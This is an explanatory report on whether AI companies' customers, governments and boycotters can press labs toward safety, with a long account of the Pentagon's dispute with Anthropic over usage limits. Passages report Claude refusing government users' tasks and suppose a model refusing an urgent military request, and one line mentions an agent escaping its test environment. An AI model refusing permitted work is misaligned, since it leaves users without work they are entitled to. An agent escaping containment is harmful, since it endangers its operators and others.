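# Can customers make AI companies safer? Business buyers, government purchasing, insurers and boycotts

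## Who pays AI companies, and how a customer can press them

Customer pressure is an attempt by an AI company's customers or suppliers to change how it behaves by withholding money or material. The companies concerned, usually called labs, are the developers that train large AI models, namely OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok). Labs need a steady income because models cost a great deal to train and run, and they need other people's writing, art and code as training material. Customers and suppliers who care about safety can ask in return for a safety assurance, which is a commitment or piece of evidence about a model that a buyer can check, such as a test report, an audit or a contract term.

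### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert O. Hirschman described two ways customers can respond to a firm whose conduct they dislike. They can leave or refuse to buy, which he called exit, or stay and complain, negotiate or set conditions, which he called voice. Exit takes little effort, but the firm learns only that something went wrong, whereas voice lets customers explain why. A complaint counts for more when the customer could easily leave, but if the customers who care most leave first, the firm is left with those who mind least.

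Hirschman also saw that competition can make exit useless. When several firms share a fault, they swap angry customers and each firm's sales hold steady. This could happen in AI, since a customer who leaves one lab over its safety record will probably sign up with another that trains similar models. Exit works better when the rival behaves differently, and it can then become a buycott, in which customers deliberately buy from a company to reward its conduct.

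Four groups can press AI companies by withholding money, usage or work. Consumers can cancel subscriptions or stop using a free service. Businesses can cut their usage or negotiate terms, and they have lawyers to help them negotiate. Governments buy on a large scale, write their own purchasing rules and can pass laws if purchasing fails. Creators (writers, artists, publishers, programmers) often don't pay AI companies, but they can try to keep their work out of the training data. Insurers have indirect influence. They sell policies to companies that use AI, and they can press those companies by excluding AI losses or setting conditions on covering them, though the companies may or may not press their AI suppliers in turn.

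### Where the money comes from

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to see because it filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.28 billion. About $13.1 billion of that, or 80%, came from businesses that pay by usage, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Individual subscriptions are part of the remaining 20%. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.96 billion, and Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* gave the run rate on 31 October as $81 billion.

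A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year, so it includes money the company has not yet earned. Ehsan (2026) explained in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds a month's subscription fees multiplied by 12, so one busy month raises the whole figure. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives only about $68 billion, and Anthropic stated in the filing that no outsider had verified the run rate.

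OpenAI is still private, so its numbers come from investor briefings that reached the press. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relied on one unnamed person for the third-quarter figure. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months before, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Business customers' share of revenue rose above half in the third quarter, according to Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026). Advertising in ChatGPT brings in about $3 billion a year, or 6% of annualized revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary that cites the Wall Street Journal. That leaves at most a little over 40% for consumer subscriptions.

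These totals are somewhat unreliable. Reports in September put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion, but within weeks the figure had dropped to $50 billion, partly because the higher one included sales that belonged to partners. The two labs also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes all sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI includes only its share of some of them, as the Russian technology site iXBT noted in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Some of Anthropic's lead therefore comes from this accounting difference, though how much is unclear.

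Google, Meta and xAI are even harder to press, because each sells its models as part of a larger business. Ehsan reported that Google Cloud grew by 103%, but that includes renting servers to Anthropic and others as well as selling models. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a customer who cancels an AI subscription in protest at their AI work affects only a small part of their income.

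None of these figures separates out what governments pay. But no single customer, government or otherwise, brought in more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the nine months to September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The five largest together brought in about a quarter, or roughly $8 billion. About 250 customers had each spent $10 million or more over twelve months, and more than 11,900 had spent $100,000 or more.

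So a handful of buyers could hurt Anthropic badly if they wished to. Observers widely believe that the top two, which together provide about a fifth of its revenue, are SpaceX and Microsoft, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Both also sell Anthropic computing power, and SpaceX owns xAI, a rival lab. They may well press Anthropic over price or supply, but it is less obvious why they would press it to test its models harder.

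### Why a free user counts for less

Most people who use AI pay nothing for it. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relayed from the Wall Street Journal. That implies more than a billion people on the free version. In the United States, only about 3% of households were paying for AI in February 2026, going by Bank of America's records of its customers' transactions. The head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, expects subscribers always to be a minority, even though he sees room to quadruple their number, according to KBIA's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?*

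A subscriber on the $20-a-month plan brings in $240 a year. Even if all of ChatGPT's advertising revenue came from free users, each would bring in less than $3. OpenAI also pays for the computing power they use, so when a free user leaves, it may save almost as much as it loses in advertising, or more.

A lab's growth suffers when free users leave. Labs report user numbers to investors as a sign of future sales, and free users are the people most likely to become subscribers. In its filing, Anthropic called individual users a "top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude at home recommend it at work. A free user who quits and tells colleagues why could lead a lab to lose a business account months later, though nobody outside the lab, and perhaps nobody inside it, would be able to trace the loss to its cause.

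Paying consumers also spend very different amounts. The top 1% of consumer AI spenders averaged $903 a month in August 2026, according to an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses*. That is about as much as 45 people pay on a $20 monthly plan, so the number of people who join a boycott is a poor guide to how much revenue it removes.

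### The arithmetic of pressure

When customers leave a lab, its loss depends on how many leave, the margin on each (revenue minus the cost of serving them), how long they stay away, and how many of them the lab replaces.

loss = leavers × monthly margin on each × months away × share not replaced

The lab has a financial reason to concede when this loss exceeds the cost of meeting the demand. The round numbers below are invented.

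| | Leavers | Monthly margin on each | Months away | Share not replaced | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boycott by subscribers | 1,000,000 | $10 | 6 | one half | $30 million |
| Boycott by free users | 10,000,000 | $0.10 | 6 | one half | $3 million |
| One large contract | 1 | $10 million | 36 | three quarters | $270 million |

If customers demand an outside audit that costs $5 million, the company would lose more than that from the subscribers' boycott or the lost contract, but not from ten million free users leaving. If they demand that it hold back a new model for three months, at a cost of $1 billion in sales, matching that loss on the same terms would take about 33 million subscribers or four large contracts. In this example, a single purchasing department has as much leverage as nine million boycotting subscribers, and it doesn't have to organise anyone else.

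When a customer leaves, an AI company loses that customer's revenue minus the cost of serving them. OpenAI spends more than two dollars for every dollar it earns (its adjusted operating margin was -109% in the third quarter), but most of that spending, such as training the next model, does not fall when a customer cancels. Kahn reported that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half, on revenue of $16.28 billion, which left about 85 cents of each dollar. Anthropic may lose more than that per dollar when a customer leaves, because it has promised at least $475 billion for computing power in coming years and must pay much of it however little customers use.

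But when customers are queuing for computing capacity, a lab can give a departing customer's share to the next in line and lose almost nothing. Fast growth also hides departures. Anthropic's run rate rose by about $10 billion in October, and losing a million subscribers at $20 a month would have offset less than one day of that growth. The same loss would cut OpenAI's run rate by half a percent, and it would show because that run rate is not growing. This suggests that a lab is easier to press when its sales have stalled, but boycott organisers cannot control when that happens.

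How easily a customer can leave depends on its contract. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn, so leaving is quick and reversible. But unless they explain why, the lab may assume the reason was price. Anthropic has been moving large customers to multi-year deals that offer lower prices in return for fixed minimum payments. A customer who signs one can't use the threat of leaving until the deal ends, so the time to ask for a safety assurance is before signing.

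A lab deciding whether to concede to a boycott should ignore the revenue it has already lost and consider only what conceding would win back or save. If the boycotters have settled in with a rival and would stay there regardless, conceding wins back nothing, and the case for it rests on discouraging the next boycott. A credible threat from customers who are still paying can therefore influence a lab more than a departure, even after the lab allows for the chance that they are bluffing. Conceding may also drive away other customers who liked things as they were, and the lab will count that lost revenue as a cost of conceding.

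Some evidence suggests that institutions do reason roughly like this. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 cases in which people made explicit demands of those who build, use or govern AI systems. The outcomes depended partly on how the institution weighed costs and benefits, and on whether a workable alternative to the disputed system existed. Successes were often partial or reversible, and the paper advises campaigners to keep up the pressure after a promise until somebody carries it out. This supports the point only loosely, because most of the people in these cases were not paying customers. The researchers also chose cases for variety and good documentation, so the cases cannot show how often pressure works.

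A lab may also concede or hold out for reasons other than money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profit against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by its co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. People in that position can refuse a profitable concession on principle or make an unprofitable one.

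### Protecting the buyer and protecting everyone else

What a customer demands matters as much as the cost of meeting the demand, because it determines who will bother to press. Some demands protect the buyer. The buyer may ask the lab not to train on its data, to keep the service available for a stated share of the time (uptime), or to pay if somebody sues the buyer over the model's output (indemnity). Other demands protect third parties, who may never have used the product. These include testing a model before release for its ability to help with weapons or break into computers, limiting such abilities, and releasing new models more slowly.

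Buyers have good reason to pay for their own protection because they get all of the benefit, but the benefit of protecting third parties is spread among many. For example, a testing programme might cost a lab $20 million a year and prevent $200 million of expected harm, spread evenly over a million firms. The programme would clearly be worth having, but each firm would gain only $200, less than the price of an hour of its lawyer's time, and would gain the same amount if another customer pressed the lab instead. Each firm therefore waits for others to act, even if all of them sincerely want the tests. Economists call this free riding.

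Safety testing is also harder to check. A customer notices when the service goes down, and a court can enforce an indemnity, but few purchasing departments could judge whether a lab looked hard enough for dangerous capabilities. A buyer who pays extra for testing may therefore get only a reassuring document.

The lab also has financial reasons to offer indemnities rather than safer models. It can sell one customer an indemnity without changing anyone else's contract, but delaying a model affects every customer and reduces sales across its whole business. Limits on what a model will do can also make it less useful to the buyer who is asked to insist on them. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that customers might move to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). A lab that raises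 its prices to cover the cost of protecting strangers gives customers one more reason to switch.

Some risks fall on both the buyer and outsiders. A software agent that breaks out of its test environment endangers the firm that runs it as well as the firms it attacks, so a buyer can want that risk tested for its own sake. A hospital or bank that answers to its patients or clients may also protect itself by protecting them. Business customers should probably focus their pressure on these shared risks, because free riding is mostly not a problem there.

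Governments differ from other customers because they buy on behalf of the public, so in principle they have reason to pay for protection that no single firm would pay for. But the ministry that signs the contract also has work it wants the model to do, and if the lab's safety limits get in the way, the ministry can use the same leverage to have them removed.

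## The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its usage limits

The customer that has pressed an AI lab hardest wanted fewer safety limits. In late 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use but kept two. The Pentagon then went further than taking its business elsewhere and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This designation bars a supplier's products from specified government contracts, including the parts that other companies carry out. Two federal courts have since issued opposing rulings on it.

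### From contract to ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and got their own version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. This history comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), and neither side disputes most of it.

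The military's terms were looser than an ordinary customer's. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not see how the department used the model, so it had to rely on the department's promise.

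In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. Under such a term, the buyer's lawyers decide what the model may be used for, and the limits change whenever the law or the government's reading of it changes.

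Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On weapons, he said Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake would do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records for millions of phones. No staff could read them all, but a model could, and laws written before such models existed may not prevent this. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

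Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. These threats seem hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

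### The orders and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that depended on it had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Anthropic from buying from a chip supplier it cannot survive without, as Axios pointed out in *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). Within days, agencies not involved in the dispute, including the Treasury and the health department, began shutting off Claude.

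On 3 March Hegseth signed a formal determination based on a four-page memo Michael had written the day before, and Anthropic received Hegseth's letter on 4 March. The letter was much narrower than the post. Amodei told customers that it covered Claude only where they used it as a direct part of a contract with the department, and that the vast majority of them were unaffected. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

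### Two statutes

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a separate court. Section 3252 of Title 10 grew out of Congress's worry in 2010 that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. It allows the secretary to exclude a source from national security systems, such as those that control weapons or handle intelligence. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA, gives executive agencies generally a similar power.

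The case turned largely on how Congress defined the risk in each.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | a person |
| What that source may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, Washington |
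| Outcome | Designation unlawful (27 August 2026) | Exclusion lawful, 2-1 (25 September 2026) |

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the president's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation, but left the department free to switch to another AI supplier. The injunction did not cover the FASCSA exclusion, so Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend it. On 8 April a three-judge panel refused. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States was by then fighting Iran. Contractors therefore remained subject to the FASCSA exclusion, even though an overlapping ban was suspended.

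### Why San Francisco ruled for Anthropic

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, but she found that the government had used national security to punish a critic, which the First Amendment forbids. For two years the department had worked under the same usage limits, praised Claude and granted Anthropic a security clearance. Nobody had raised a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute became public. Michael's memo then gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk.

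She also found that the government's technical case had failed. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave sworn evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new model before use. The government offered no rebuttal. It argued instead that a future model might arrive with hidden changes, but conceded that Anthropic's models were no riskier in this respect than any other company's.

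Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, and that the government had given it no notice or chance to reply before acting. She found no explanation of why a government that feared sabotage was also discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding software vulnerabilities. The National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos in April, according to news reports in the court record.

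### Why Washington ruled for the government

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Because the case concerned national security, they asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that they read FASCSA as requiring no bad motive, so a supplier's good intentions do not matter if its product might fail the military in a way that endangers it.

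Their evidence for that danger was that Claude had refused tasks from government users, and that Anthropic and the department had disagreed over whether the terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Both look weaker in Lin's record. The refusals she described happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. The disagreement started when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a remark to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Under a test of reasonableness, however, the government only had to show that an official could sensibly worry about a future incident, not that either of these was serious.

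Katsas and Rao also accepted that Anthropic could influence the software because it trains the model and might supply updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, another law firm, objected in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that this reasoning would make almost any supplier a risk, such as a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills.

The two rulings are compatible in how they read the statutes. The D.C. judges did not dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The free speech findings are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government acted because of what Anthropic had said in public, while Katsas found "no causal connection" and held that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential. Part of the difference may be that Lin was reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's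 posts as orders, including their insults about "Radical Left" politics and "virtue-signaling", while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the formal exclusion. But the same secretary made both decisions within a week, so this can't fully explain the difference.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read FASCSA as requiring the same malicious intent as section 3252, so she would have found the exclusion unlawful. Anthropic had made a similar argument from the wording. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and lawyers often read the last, general item in such a list as the same kind of thing as the items before it. If "manipulate" covers any influence a developer has over its own product, the earlier words add very little. But the majority could respond that the list also includes "extract data" and that Congress worded the two statutes differently.

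### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026).

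Full courts rarely grant such requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with California. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are not many, though, and by 2 December the same court had declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations (Lotshaw, 2026, *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*). Four of the judges, however, gave a reason specific to that case.

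The exclusion still stands, but its reach is unclear. Steptoe noted in October that the department had still not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, which it must do to apply the ban broadly. Contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it and stop if the department tells them to. Whether this also covers a contractor's internal software, such as payroll, will depend on the case.

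### The strongest case for the Pentagon

The government's best argument holds even if Anthropic acts in good faith. Suppose a headquarters relies on Claude to sort reports during an attack, and the model declines a request because it resembles something Anthropic trained it to refuse. The headquarters would then lack an answer it needed immediately. Testing beforehand helps only with situations the testers thought of. At the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

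Contract limits create a similar problem even if the model never refuses. Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic seems to have offered this as flexibility, but to a military planner it means someone outside the chain of command must answer the phone before an operation can go ahead.

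The exclusion of contractors follows from the same reasoning. If a company builds Claude into a targeting system and sells it to the army, Anthropic's restrictions come with it. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael asked, "Who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" He complained that Anthropic's terms also forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions go well beyond the two that Lin recorded as the sticking points, so Michael may have been describing the terms for ordinary customers.

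The dispute is also about who should decide how the military uses Anthropic's models. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued that a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters have no say over Anthropic's usage policy, whereas they can remove a president whose wars they dislike.

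These are good reasons to buy from somebody else, and probably to keep Claude out of weapons that other firms build. They don't justify Hegseth's original ban on all commercial activity, or Trump's order to agencies that have nothing to do with war. The department also kept using Claude to support operations against Iran after the talks failed, according to CNBC reporting cited by Freedom Bunker. That is somewhat at odds with these reasons, though a customer may keep using a tool it distrusts while it looks for another. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the department claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and promised not to rely on a single supplier again.

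### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's supporters worry mainly about what could happen to other AI developers. Seventeen former senior national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, asked the D.C. Circuit on 20 October to rehear the case. They argued that no company can keep its promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk. They also called the process a sham because Hegseth announced the result four days before he signed the determination.

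A lab that keeps a limit the department dislikes would normally risk only its contract, which in Anthropic's case was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated in court that the full set of orders would cost it multiple billions of dollars in 2026. If the estimate is right, the government made keeping the same two limits at least twenty times as expensive. Other labs would have to consider that risk when drawing up their terms or deciding whether to publicly criticise the government's use of AI.

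A supporter of the government could reply that the deterrent applies only to labs that sell to the military, and that a lab can keep its limits by staying out of that market. But under the February orders, leaving the market would not have protected Anthropic. Amodei had offered to help the department switch to another supplier, and Hegseth's post still threatened Anthropic's trade with companies that merely had military contracts of their own. The D.C. Circuit upheld only the exclusion from the department's supply chain, but that still affects Anthropic's sales to defence contractors.

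The threat did not make Anthropic concede. In November Michael was still complaining that Anthropic would not do what the department needed. The government may have weakened its own threat, because a threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying would remove it. Lin read a later government filing as a concession that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the terms on 27 February. Anthropic's unusual ownership, which lets its leaders put principle ahead of profit, may also have helped it hold out.

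### What other labs accepted

If punishing a developer for its safeguards deters others, other labs' military contracts should now contain fewer safeguards. The evidence is thin and mostly dates from before the designation. Hegseth's January memorandum required "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. At the February meeting he told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. This suggests that rival labs had accepted the term or at least had not fought it. But Hegseth was bargaining and had reason to make Anthropic sound easy to replace. The memorandum also does not prove that every contract contains the clause.

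OpenAI is a partial exception. It announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and it claimed to have kept safeguards. The deal fed the QuitGPT boycott. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater", but he was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his memo is not enough to establish what safeguards OpenAI obtained.

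Some employees of rival labs supported Anthropic, unlike their employers' sales teams. A group of OpenAI and Google staff filed a brief in a personal capacity backing Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket. In San Francisco, 38 people from major AI companies warned that the orders would chill professional debate about catastrophic misuse.

If the other labs had accepted the term before anybody punished Anthropic, then most of the department's leverage came from competition. The department could credibly threaten to leave because other suppliers would accept the term. Hirschman's point about exit applies in reverse here, because a customer who wants fewer limits needs only one lab that will agree.

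### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, which drew on the IPO prospectus. The $200 million agreement was worth at most about 1% of the revenue run rate Anthropic had reached by January 2026. The main risk to its income came from other customers that also sold to the government.

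Anthropic told Lin's court that the orders, if they stood in full, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department by 50 to 100%. Anthropic was seeking emergency relief, so these estimates are probably high. Around the same time, Amodei was reassuring customers that most of them had nothing to worry about. Each statement suited Anthropic's interests with the audience that heard it, but the two are compatible because the estimates assumed Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, while Amodei was describing the narrower letter.

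The documented losses are much smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers wrote to ask what the orders meant for them. Trade associations told the court that members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some would have to re-engineer products that include Claude.

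Anthropic's sales run rate had passed $9 billion by January 2026, up from $4 billion in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. It then rose to $47 billion by late May, as Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reported, and it reached $81 billion at the end of October. This growth does not show that the designation did no harm, or that defying the Pentagon was good for business.

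There are reasons to doubt both. Lin issued her injunction 27 days after the first order, before most of the threatened damage could happen. For that reason, she gave little weight to Anthropic's growth figures, which the government had cited as proof that the company had suffered no stigma.

Demand for coding tools is the most likely explanation for most of the growth. Futurum, an analyst firm, credited it mainly to business adoption and Claude Code, which lets programmers hand whole tasks to Claude. Claude Code's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion in November 2025 to $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to inter.capital, an investor's page with an interest in the story. That rise began before Hegseth's deadline, so the dispute cannot have started it. Some customers may have chosen Claude in sympathy, as a buycott, but revenue totals can't be used to tell them apart from programmers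 who simply liked the product.

Growth this fast could hide a real loss of sales. Even a $2 billion loss would be only about 6% of the $33 billion Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026. Measuring the loss would require comparing Anthropic's sales to defence contractors with its sales to similar firms that have no military work, and Anthropic has not published those figures.

Anthropic evidently thinks the risk persists. It warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its shares fell towards their offer price the morning that Michael called it a supply chain risk on television, but they had been falling since the previous day's opening, so the interview can't explain the whole decline.

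A different government measure interrupted far more of Anthropic's business. In June the Department of Commerce imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers until the restrictions were lifted. The Pentagon could cancel its own contract and frighten other contractors, but the export order cut off paying customers who had never dealt with the government from both models.

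## Government purchasing rules that set conditions for AI

The Pentagon pressed a single supplier over its terms, but civilian governments mostly rely on standing rules that apply to every vendor. Since 2025, several have written rules specifically for AI. Few US federal laws regulate how developers train or test models, so purchasing rules are among the few federal conditions that affect the model itself.

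### How a purchasing rule binds a company

A federal purchasing rule starts as an executive order, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, turns into a memorandum that agencies must follow. Agencies then put the required terms into their invitations to bid and their contracts. The terms bind a vendor only once it signs, so a lab that dislikes them can decline to sell. Many agencies buy through resellers or software firms, which then have to persuade the lab to cooperate.

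A vendor that breaks a term can lose the contract and may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. If it knowingly bills the government while hiding a breach that mattered to payment, it can also owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act, plus a penalty for each false claim. Whistleblowers can bring these cases themselves and keep a share of the money, so a lab's own employee could enforce a term that the agency never checked. For serious misconduct, an agency can also debar a company from federal contracts generally, usually for up to three years.

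Much depends on whether a term is "material", meaning that breaching it would have affected the decision to pay. An agency can label a term material in the contract, but the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that the label alone is not enough. If the agency knows about a breach and keeps paying, that is strong evidence that the term was not material. An agency that overlooks breaches because it needs the model therefore weakens its own remedy.

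### The budget office's three memoranda

OMB issued two of its memoranda in April 2025. One of them, M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to National Law Review, agencies must provide human oversight of these systems, offer remedies or appeals to the people affected, and stop or pause any use that doesn't meet the requirements. Agencies must also publish a yearly list of their AI uses and justify any waivers.

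These duties fall on the agency, and the vendor supplies only the information the agency needs to assess its own use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, reportedly uses a language model to support its reviews of clinical protocols, as Lawfare noted. If that use counts as high-impact, the FDA has to arrange the human oversight, not the lab that made the model.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) requires agencies to obtain "effective and trustworthy AI capabilities", but its concrete terms mostly protect the buyer. Agencies should stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent and avoid depending on one supplier. A large part of the memorandum's purpose was speed. When the White House (2025) announced the two memoranda, an official in the federal chief information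 officer's office blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for slow adoption.

Federal purchasing rules later addressed political content. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, carries out President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for every large language model (the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude) that an agency buys. The model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and it must acknowledge uncertainty. Its developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

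At a minimum, agencies must request four things from the vendor:

- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises things like training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

Large labs already publish most of what the minimum requires, so meeting it takes them little extra work. An agency that wants more can ask which outputs the safety filters block, how the vendor tested for bias, and whether anyone changed the model to satisfy a foreign regulator. OMB told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Agencies then judge compliance mostly from documents the vendor has written.

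The model card is the part most relevant to general safety. OMB lets agencies use these documents to compare bids if the invitation to bid includes the relevant criteria, so an agency could favour the lab that tested most thoroughly for dangerous abilities, but OMB does not require this. Officials could use the question about blocked outputs to check that the model refuses dangerous requests, or to object that a refusal is ideological.

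Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's (2026) mandatory policy, which also covers the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, is dated 8 May. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

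### The General Services Administration's clause

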